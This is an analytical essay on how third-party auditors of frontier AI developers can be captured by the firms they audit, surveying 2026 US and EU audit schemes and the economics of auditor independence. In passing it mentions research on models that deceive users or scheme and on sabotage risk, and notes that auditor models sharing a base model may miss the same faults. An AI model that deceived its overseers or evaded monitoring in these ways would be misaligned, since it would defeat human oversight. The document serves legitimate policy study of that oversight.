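# Capture of third-party AI auditors, and what industry-funded pools and insurers would change

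## What an AI auditor does and how an auditor can be captured

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an organisation that belongs to neither the developer nor the government examines the developer's systems, practices or claims. It then gives a verdict for customers, investors, insurers, legislators and anyone whom a failure could harm to rely on. They need the verdict because they cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the internal test results or the records of release decisions, which are confidential, often for good reasons.

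*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account of the practice. Its many authors include staff of organisations that would do the auditing and two people from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance venture. It defines an audit as verification and evaluation, both of which require deep access to non-public information. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing a system, or the organisation that runs it, against a standard. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), adds the conventional split by who does the work: a company conducts a first-party audit on its own products, a customer or the customer's contractor conducts a second-party audit, and an "ostensibly independent" body conducts a third-party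 audit. The word "ostensibly" is needed because some people would call a consultant hired by the audited company a third-party auditor.

An auditor can test a model, check whether a developer followed its own rules, or judge whether those rules are adequate. Suppose a developer has published a rule that it will not release a model able to give reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack unless certain safeguards are in place. To test the model, the auditor sets it hacking tasks and reports how it did. To audit compliance, the auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, recorded the results honestly and held the release until the safeguards worked. To judge adequacy, the auditor decides whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. A second team can repeat a test and can reread the records behind a compliance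 finding. Honest experts have more room to disagree about adequacy, so an auditor's leniency is harder to detect there.

Outside assessors have so far mostly tested models. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors rarely verified specific claims, partly because developers' published safety frameworks are often too vague to verify. They also found little work on whether safeguards are adequate against a clearly defined threat. METR, a non-profit evaluator, came closer than most to judging adequacy when it reviewed the methods and evidence in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

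A verdict's value also depends on how thoroughly the auditor investigated. The same proposal sorts audits into four assurance levels. At the first, a small team works for a few weeks, takes the company's statements largely at face value and would miss any intentional concealment. At the second, auditors spend months and rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Third-level auditors could catch most concealment, and fourth-level auditors could catch even well-resourced deception, but the proposal described both levels as out of reach in January 2026. The proposal calls its cost estimates loose. They start at $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit and reach several million dollars a year at the fourth level. For the third level and above, the proposal would require someone other than the developer to pay.

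### What capture means

The theory of capture grew out of the study of government agencies. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation as a rule "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want the state to provide subsidies, keep out new rivals, curb substitute products, or fix prices. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. Industries tend to get their way because each firm has a great deal at stake, while each member of the public has very little. The article has become the standard reference for regulatory capture, although it does not contain the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

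Later writers have used the term both widely and narrowly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a wide definition from *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó's 2006 review of the theory and evidence: the process through which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* draws a narrower definition from the same review, which covers only regulated firms that manipulate the authorities supposed to supervise them.

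Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, wanted a definition under which a claim of capture could be shown to be wrong. They say capture occurs when an industry, by its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture must therefore provide three things: an account of the public interest that someone could dispute, evidence that policy moved away from it, and evidence that the industry intended the move and plausibly caused it. They criticised Stigler's followers for inferring who had designed a rule from who gained by it. Since every rule benefits someone, that method will almost always find someone to name as the designer.

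Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a fresh start. Stigler mostly had in mind industries that wanted more rules to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken the rules or their enforcement, and this would include a safety audit that passes everyone.

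Bribery is one way to capture an official, but *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points to others: the industry's greater expertise, the movement of staff between regulator and firm, and power over what reaches the agenda.

An auditor can miss a danger through honest error without being captured. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy, just as an American football team that gambles on fourth down and fails may still have made the right call.

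An auditor can even err repeatedly in the client's favour without anyone influencing it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers AI auditors built on the same model as the system they check, so that both tend to miss the same faults. If each misses one fault in ten and their misses are independent, one fault in a hundred gets past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 5.5 in a hundred. Changing who pays the auditor would not reduce that correlation.

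Using the industry's knowledge is legitimate and, in AI, hard to avoid. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes some industry participation in policy as inevitable and desirable, and reserves the word capture for influence that ends in regulation unjustly favouring private interests. By the same standard, an auditor can properly ask a developer's engineers how a safeguard works, but should not take their word that it is good enough.

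### Capture in AI policy

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and information management in 9. Most interviewees worried more about corrosive capture, which leaves regulation weak or absent, than about rules that would shut out newcomers. Most also did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. These are informed opinions from a small sample, gathered when there was little AI regulation to capture, so they are better evidence about the channels of influence than about the extent of capture.

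*Law Proofing the Future* still gives reasons to expect trouble: the technology changes fast, the firms know far more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture as an argument against a central government regulator. But private regulators can be captured too. Wei and colleagues list them, along with academics and the media, among the intermediaries through which companies can reach policymakers indirectly.

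### How an auditor differs from an agency

The clearest difference between an auditor and a government agency is that a client can usually replace its auditor. An agency's jurisdiction is set by law, so a firm that dislikes the agency must lobby, sue or wait. One exception was the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US banking regulator that depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, much as an auditor depends on its clients. Kwak describes it as apparently courting these "customers" with the promise of lax regulation. It even let one lender, IndyMac, backdate an injection of capital to look sounder than it was.

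Auditors' work is also less public than regulators' work. AI assessors mostly work under individually negotiated confidential contracts. By contrast, when another US banking regulator proposed in 2003 to override state laws, it had to publish the plan and received more than 2,700 comment letters. It kept the core of the plan anyway, but outsiders could see what it had done and who had objected.

An auditor's capture is in one respect easier to establish than a regulator's. People disagree about what AI regulation should achieve in the public interest (the 17 interviews produced 14 different goals). A test result or compliance finding, however, is either right or wrong, and someone else can check it by repeating the inspection (a back-check). This advantage is smaller when the auditor is judging whether a rule is adequate.

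Requiring intent makes for a poor definition of auditor capture. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract may soften a finding without being asked, and perhaps without noticing. Brundage and colleagues expect "conscious or unconscious bias" wherever auditors compete for the business of the firms they judge. Auditor capture is therefore better defined by its result, which is that the auditor's verdicts regularly serve the audited firms and not the people who rely on them. Dropping intent increases the risk of the loose accusations that Carpenter and Moss complained about, so the definition has to require a regular pattern. One lenient report is not enough to show capture, but a run of verdicts that all favour the client and that back-checks contradict comes close.

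### The channels

Capture can begin with the choice of auditor. A developer that picks its own auditor can go auditor shopping, looking for the one likely to be most lenient. For example, it might approach three firms and hire the one that proposes the narrowest scope.

Payment can influence an auditor even when the fee does not depend on the verdict, because the auditor wants to be hired again. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer will be reluctant to fail it. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that this limit may be too low for AI auditing, because there are so few frontier developers to serve.

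An auditor has a larger financial stake in keeping a client when it also sells that client other services. Arthur Andersen, for example, sold consulting to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, while auditing its accounts.

Equity and the prospect of future jobs influence individual testers. A tester who still holds shares in a former employer loses money if a critical report delays a launch, and those shares may be hard to sell quickly while the company remains private. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) uses a formal model to show why a firm may prefer to offer a lucrative job later rather than a bribe now. Everyone can see the hiring, so it shows others that the firm rewards leniency. They find that allowing such moves only after certain kinds of report usually works better than banning them outright.

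A developer that controls access and information can influence what the auditor finds and what anyone else hears about it. It could give a friendly evaluator four weeks with its next model and a critical one four days. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicted reporting of an audit that the consultancy ORCAA carried out for HireVue, a maker of hiring software, as an example of what happens when the company controls how an auditor's findings reach the public.

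A developer that can influence the standard doesn't need a lenient auditor. If the developer's own rule promises only "appropriate" testing, even a scrupulous auditor will find it hard to record a breach.

Capture through a shared outlook is the hardest kind to prove. Kwak calls it cultural capture, and ProMarket, an online publication on business and regulation, summarises its three mechanisms: regulators lean towards the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they regard as higher in status, and people they know. An evaluator who trained with a developer's researchers, admires them and meets them socially may find their reassurance more persuasive than a stranger's warning. The field is small enough for this to matter, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred full-time staff are dedicated to safety evaluation.

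### Three arrangements and three points of attack

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades an auditor's independence by who controls it. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by a second team under the same management, and then by a separate organisation that the audited firm pays, which is how most third-party algorithmic audits work. The highest grade goes to an auditor that someone else appoints and pays, and that has enforceable rights of access. The two main candidates for that outside role are a verification pool and an insurer-verifier. A verification pool is a common fund, filled by industry fees, that pays auditors and may also choose them. An insurer-verifier covers the developer's liability and either assesses the developer's safety itself or owns or hires the auditor that does. Four questions distinguish these arrangements from the usual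 one, in which the developer pays the auditor.

| | Who pays the auditor? | Who chooses? | Who sees the report? | Who bears the cost of a wrong verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays | The developer under audit | The developer | The developer first; others as contract or law provides | Mostly the people harmed; the developer if courts hold it liable; the auditor through its reputation |
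| Verification pool | All developers, through fees to the fund | The pool, a random draw or a rota; in some designs still the developer | Depends on the pool's rules | Much the same people, unless the pool penalises bad audits |
| Insurer-verifier | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | The insurer; others only if contract or law provides | The insurer up to the policy limit; beyond it, the developer and the people harmed |

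In every row, the money originally comes from the developers, but the rows differ in who can withhold it from a particular auditor. A pool can pay for audits while still letting each developer pick its auditor, which leaves auditor shopping unchanged. None of the three models by itself determines who writes the standard or whether the auditor shares the developer's outlook. Brundage and colleagues think funding by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. However, they found too little evidence on the alternatives to recommend any one model.

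If a pool or an insurer pays the auditor instead of the developer, the developer has a reason to influence the pool or insurer. If the largest developers hold the seats on a pool's board, they can deny a strict auditor further assignments without ever speaking to the auditor. An insurer that competes for developers' premiums may learn to hire lenient inspectors, and developers would then shop for a lenient insurer instead of a lenient auditor.

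The overseer, the body that licenses, inspects and disciplines auditors, stands above both. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone. Olney said that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter records a prediction and does not show that the commission was captured. But it illustrates what a firm could gain from a friendly overseer, which would reassure the public while supervising little. Back-checks can expose a captured auditor only if the body that orders them, and the one that acts on the results, are still willing to find fault.

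## How AI auditors are chosen and paid in 2026

Illinois, California, the leading bill in Congress and a White House accord with six AI companies all let a developer choose and pay its own auditor. They differ in which financial ties they forbid, who may read the report, and whether anyone supervises the auditor. Anthropic has proposed paying auditors from a common fund instead, and others would make insurance compulsory, but under the schemes now taking effect, the developer still pays its own auditor.

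### Who does the work now

The best-known evaluators developed outside that arrangement. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, relies mainly on donations. It has said that it takes no payment from developers for evaluating their models, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Even without fees, METR has not always had full control of its reports. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required the right to review and approve the text because METR had seen sensitive information. METR said that none of its other published reports had carried that condition.

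Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive their users and developers, started with philanthropic grants. It has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and in 2025 it published a study with OpenAI on training models not to scheme. Joint research gives an evaluator access and knowledge that would be hard to get otherwise, but the evaluator may have to criticise its research partner's model a few months later.

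Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to work out how outsiders should audit frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* is its main proposal. *Fortune* reported at the launch that AVERI's donors included Fathom (a group that campaigns for licensed verifiers), the AI Underwriting Company, and some employees of frontier developers. AVERI does no audits itself, so donors can't pay it for a favorable verdict, but some of them have a stake in which kind of auditing becomes standard. None of the American schemes has adopted AVERI's main safeguard, outside payment for the deepest audits.

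Commercial firms already audit hiring software and companies' information security, and developers may turn to them once the law requires annual audits. In a client alert, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins suggests considering firms with experience in cybersecurity, algorithmic auditing or SOC 2, a standard type of report on how a company protects its customers' data. The law firm expects few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors and compliance consultants may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the institutional independence the law requires.

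### The White House accord

The nearest deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks each company for four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

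The accord creates no legal duty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

It also came without dates. The companies agreed on these with the administration's AI task force in early December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

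On that timetable, a company can pick its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will check. It would negotiate the scope of the audit while still writing those standards, and could adjust either to suit the other. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set industry-wide standards and best practices. An auditor hired under the accord would therefore report to its client's board on whether the client meets standards the client wrote, perhaps with help from its competitors. The main safeguard against a lenient report is the board committee's independence, but the companies appoint their own boards.

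### Illinois: a compulsory audit with an unsupervised auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent third-party safety audits of frontier models. Earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York only require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties. Under SB 315, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must retain an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

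The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the auditor's services, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The auditor must be competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier safety.

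These rules would stop a developer from hiring its own subsidiary or offering a bonus for a clean report, but they would do little about an auditor's incentive to please the developer in order to be hired again. The Act does not define a financial interest. Shares plainly count, but a fee that makes up most of an auditor's income presumably does not, since the same clause allows the developer to pay the auditor. The audit clause does not require rotation, cap the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client, or set a cooling-off period for staff who move between auditors and developers. It also assigns nobody to license auditors or check their work. A developer that dislikes its auditor can hire a different one the next year without explaining why.

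The developer also keeps considerable control over information. It can stop the auditor from taking notes, copying documents or removing them from the premises, but only to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It receives the report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The copy it must send to the state is also redacted. Illinois requires the developer to describe and justify each redaction, but a reader who cannot see the missing passage cannot check the justification.

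The auditor reports whether a developer has substantially complied with the framework it wrote for managing catastrophic risk and with the Act's other requirements on publication and reporting. Another team could check those findings against the same records, but Illinois has not arranged for anyone to do so.

### The FRONTIER Act: stronger reporting, unfinished rules on independence

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed a federal scheme with two kinds of auditor. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require "large" developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, to have an annual compliance audit on almost the same terms as in Illinois. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework. "Very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion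 and at least $10 billion of development spending over the same period, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor that the Department of Commerce licenses, to judge whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough.

The bill gives the developer little control over the IVO's findings. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not have a finished report softened before officials saw it. Each report would have to describe any material limits on the IVO's access. The developer would then have 14 days to explain its response to the recommended fixes, and the IVO would have seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether that response was adequate.

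If an IVO came to think that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to say so within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The developer would publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If officials suspected that the developer had redacted too much, a new Under Secretary for AI Security could examine the full text and rule on the redactions.

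Section 5 of the bill requires a very large developer to retain a licensed IVO but lets the developer choose which one. It does not set a fee, require rotation or impose a cooling-off period on people who move between an IVO and a developer. Elsewhere, the bill bars developers from making a compliance auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, but section 5 does not repeat that rule for IVOs.

Section 3 requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding within 180 days of enactment, and to license only applicants that have demonstrated their independence from the AI industry. Those rules could fill every gap in section 5, but they could also be weak. The companies they would affect have good reason to take part in the rulemaking.

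An IVO would also have wide discretion. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose one IVO estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a model contributes to a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and many commercially successful models would bring larger benefits than that. If another IVO puts the chance at one in twenty and the damage at $1 trillion, the expected loss is $50 billion a year, and the same model might fail. Repeating the hacking tests would not show which estimate was right. A developer that knew how each IVO tended to estimate could hire the one more likely to approve its model.

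The bill does give the overseer some means of catching a lenient IVO. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, although the bill does not require a different IVO to conduct it. The rules would also require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make.

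Lawsuits would do much less to deter a lenient IVO. The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to take on the work, since a small evaluator could not survive a billion-dollar claim. But it would leave nearly all of the deterrence to the Under Secretary. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, would report to Congress each year on the market for IVOs and any threats to their independence.

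### California: the liability shield disappears

SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 9 September 2026, creates IVOs in California but does not require anyone to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an IVO. It must consider whether the applicant manages its conflicts of interest and whether its operations and management are independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

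The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, and the grounds must include conflicts of interest. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. The law does not require anyone to publish the audits. Developers can also influence the standards, because the agency must convene working groups that include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

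The 2025 version of the bill offered developers a much larger reward for being audited. It would have let private bodies designated by the state attorney general certify AI models. A developer sued for personal injury or property damage could then have defeated the claim by proving certification, which would have served as an affirmative defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April, called this "civil immunity".

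Legislators first weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence, and later dropped the presumption too. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the successive drafts. Under the final law, the fact that a developer underwent an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A claimant can still argue that an audit the developer presents in court was worthless.

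A captured auditor is less dangerous without the liability shield. Under the 2025 draft, a lenient certificate could have left an injured person with no claim, so a developer facing large liabilities would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. But removing the shield also gives developers less reason to hire an IVO at all. The law also requires the agency to state on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Demand will depend on whether courts, customers or insurers come to value the audits.

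The kind of audit also changed between drafts. An earlier draft included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *SB 813*. A later draft covered audits of whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security under state law. The final version covers audits of the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, so the auditor mostly examines how the company manages itself, as in Illinois.

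### Connecticut and the European Union

Connecticut is starting with a pilot, described in an official bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The pilot begins on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, a company that sells algorithm audits. A research institute at the University of Connecticut must evaluate the programme and make recommendations. This is a rare chance to collect evidence on auditors' leniency, if the institute has someone repeat a sample of the audits. It will learn much less if it only asks participants how the pilot went.

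Developers can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test any of their models that pose systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators, but a developer that would prefer no outside test has little reason to search hard.

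| Scheme | Who selects and pays | Barred interests | Who gets the report | Who oversees the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer does both | A financial interest of either in the other; payment that depends on the result | The developer; the state and the public get redacted copies | Nobody |
| California SB 813 (voluntary) | The developer may do both | Payment that depends on the result; operational or management dependence | No publication rule for audits | Government Operations Agency, which can withdraw the IVO title |
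| FRONTIER Act bill, compliance audit | The developer does both | As in Illinois | The developer; the public gets a redacted copy | No licensing body |
| FRONTIER Act bill, IVO assessment | The developer retains a licensed IVO | To be set by regulation | Government and developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer appoints the evaluator | Financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | The EU's AI Office, alongside the developer's own report on the model | No licensing body; the AI Office supervises developers |
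| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer hires the auditor | None specified beyond independence | A committee of the developer's board | Nobody |

### The case for competing verifiers

The FRONTIER Act and SB 813 both draw on "regulatory markets", an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put forward in April 2023. The government decides what the rules should achieve and licenses private regulators, which compete over how best to achieve it. Hadfield restated the model in Fathom's press release welcoming the Connecticut pilot, saying that government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts verify them, and companies opt in for the benefits of being verified. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that Fathom also sponsored SB 813.

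Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that technical tests written into statute will be out of date within a year or two, and that civil service pay rarely attracts people who could work at a frontier developer. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects a market for verifiers to attract former engineers from the large AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. Each verifier would build up a track record, and the Department of Commerce could revoke its licence for biased or shoddy work.

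Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that developers volunteer for certification by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This would solve California's current demand problem. It would also recreate the danger in the 2025 draft of SB 813, because the more legal protection a certificate carries, the more a developer gains from a lenient certifier.

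The problem with the market argument is that the developer is the customer. King writes that no developer wants an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. That is probably true, but a developer may be just as reluctant to hire an IVO known for delaying launches. An auditor can be quick, cheap and pleasant to deal with by looking less closely. The public would gain from stricter audits but does not choose the auditor.

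Competition could still favour strict verifiers if outsiders could tell good work from bad, because developers would then want a certificate that impressed insurers and customers. At present, outsiders mostly can't tell. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) grants that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but calls effective assessment an "open technical and policy challenge" and finds little agreement even on which risks matter most. A track record doesn't help much either when the harm is a rare catastrophe. If a negligent IVO approved models with a one in a hundred chance of disaster each year, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one, and its record would then look the same as a careful competitor's.

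The argument for licensed competition therefore depends heavily on how the Under Secretary oversees IVOs. If the Under Secretary regularly ordered back-checks by a different IVO and revoked licences for missed faults, IVOs could benefit from being strict even though developers choose them. If the Under Secretary acted only after disasters, IVOs would compete mainly for developers' approval. The bill allows either approach. King supports the bill and worries more about its coverage, pointing out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on development and escape the IVO requirement because it had not yet earned any revenue.

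### Few clients and few experts

The market will also be very small, because the White House accord has only six signatories. If one auditor had all six as clients, charged them equal fees and had no other income, each client would supply about 17 per cent of its revenue, which is above the usual threshold in other professions. If two auditors had three clients each on the same terms, each client would supply a third of its auditor's revenue. An auditor could reduce this dependence by selling other services to other companies, as the large accounting firms do, but a specialist in frontier safety could not.

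The FRONTIER Act's deadline for retaining an IVO would also start running before a market existed. Existing very large developers would have to retain one within a year of the first licence being granted to an IVO with capacity to take on work. If only one or two IVOs had licences by then, developers would have less opportunity to shop around, but the Under Secretary would find it very hard to revoke a licence, since the audits might stop.

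Auditors that need people who understand frontier models will often hire them from the companies that build those models, as King hopes. Many of these people will have been paid partly in shares. Illinois's ban on financial interests applies to the auditor as a party to the contract. For individuals, the law requires the report to list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. It does not expressly require an engineer with a large holding in the developer to sell the shares or stay off the team. The disclosure also comes after the audit is done, when the developer decides what to redact.

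Some critics see a different kind of bias. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which the researcher Paul Christiano founded. In March 2024, when the US government was preparing to appoint Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency objected. They feared that his ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have funded much of the research on AI safety, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The government appointed him the following month.

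If such ties do bias an evaluator, they probably bias it towards alarm, whereas a captured auditor would be too lenient. A back-check could catch both errors. The accusation still matters for selection, because it gives a developer a respectable reason to prefer a commercial firm over a critical non-profit. Excluding everyone with links to the movement would also remove many of the few people who can do the work.

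### The dispute over contact with METR

An auditor depends on what a developer's staff will tell it, and this became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to the company, an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

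The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

It is unclear from these accounts who was right, and both could be partly true. A company can have good reasons to limit what its staff share with outsiders, and an employee assigned to work with an evaluator could break such a rule while trying to do the job well. Either way, other employees who work with evaluators now know that they might lose their jobs over a misjudged message, and some will share less.

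A law could reduce that risk by giving auditors a right to question staff. The FRONTIER Act would do so, since it lists personnel among the things both kinds of auditor may access. The Illinois law gives auditors access only to "materials". It also protects employees from retaliation for reporting dangers, but Latham & Watkins describe that protection as covering disclosures to the state agency or other authorities, and an auditor hired by the developer is probably neither.

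## What economic theory predicts about who pays the auditor

The American laws and bills mostly stop a developer from paying its auditor more for a pass, but they let the developer hire someone else the following year. Economists have studied that kind of relationship for more than forty years, mainly in financial auditing and credit ratings. Much of their reasoning fits into one comparison. An auditor that has found a serious problem gains by passing the client anyway when

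(chance of keeping the work after a pass − chance after a fail) × value of the work > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

The value of the work is what the auditor would lose without it. An auditor with other customers waiting would lose only the profit on the contract, while a specialist with salaried staff and no other customers would lose nearly the whole fee. Exposure means that someone shows the pass was unjustified.

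Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's future work is worth $10 million to its auditor, which expects a 90 per cent chance of keeping the work if it passes the developer and a 50 per cent chance if it fails it. Leniency then raises the auditor's chance of keeping the work by 40 percentage points, which is worth $4 million on average. If leniency has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $40 million, the average cost is $2 million, so leniency is more profitable than honesty. With the other figures unchanged, honesty would be more profitable if the difference in the chance of keeping the work fell below 20 percentage points, if the chance of exposure rose above 10 per cent, or if the cost of exposure exceeded $80 million.

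### Why a client is worth keeping

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained in 1981 why an auditor might value a client so highly even in a competitive market. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out the argument. An auditor learns a client's systems during the first audit, so later audits cost it less than they would cost a newcomer. Rival auditors therefore bid below cost for the first contract, a practice called low-balling, because they expect to earn the money back later.

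Say a first audit costs any auditor $3 million and each repeat costs the incumbent $2 million. The incumbent can charge $2.5 million for a repeat, which is less than a newcomer's costs, and keep $0.5 million. An auditor that expects four repeats can afford to cut its first fee by $2 million, but it never recovers that money if the client leaves after one year. The later surpluses, which economists call client-specific quasi-rents, therefore give the client bargaining power over its auditor. A ban on fees that depend on the verdict doesn't remove this power, because the auditor still loses the surpluses if the client leaves, even when every year's fee is fixed in advance.

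DeAngelo also argued that an auditor caught cheating for one client could lose its other clients, so their business serves as a "collateral bond" for its honesty. DeAngelo therefore expected large audit firms to be more independent than small ones. In the worked example, the $40 million loss could represent four other clients worth $10 million each. At a 5 per cent chance of exposure, honesty would be more profitable only if the auditor had more than eight other clients of that size. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so an auditor that worked for all of them would have five other clients at stake when it judged any one. The expected cost of leniency would then be $2.5 million, well below the $4 million gain.

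The bond also depends on other clients wanting to leave an auditor that has lost its credibility. A company that hired the auditor to impress investors will want to leave, but a developer that only needs to satisfy a legal requirement may stay. Simunic and Stein criticised DeAngelo for saying little about why clients would want better audits. They also pointed out that nobody had yet shown that auditors' costs fall as much with experience of a client as the theory assumes.

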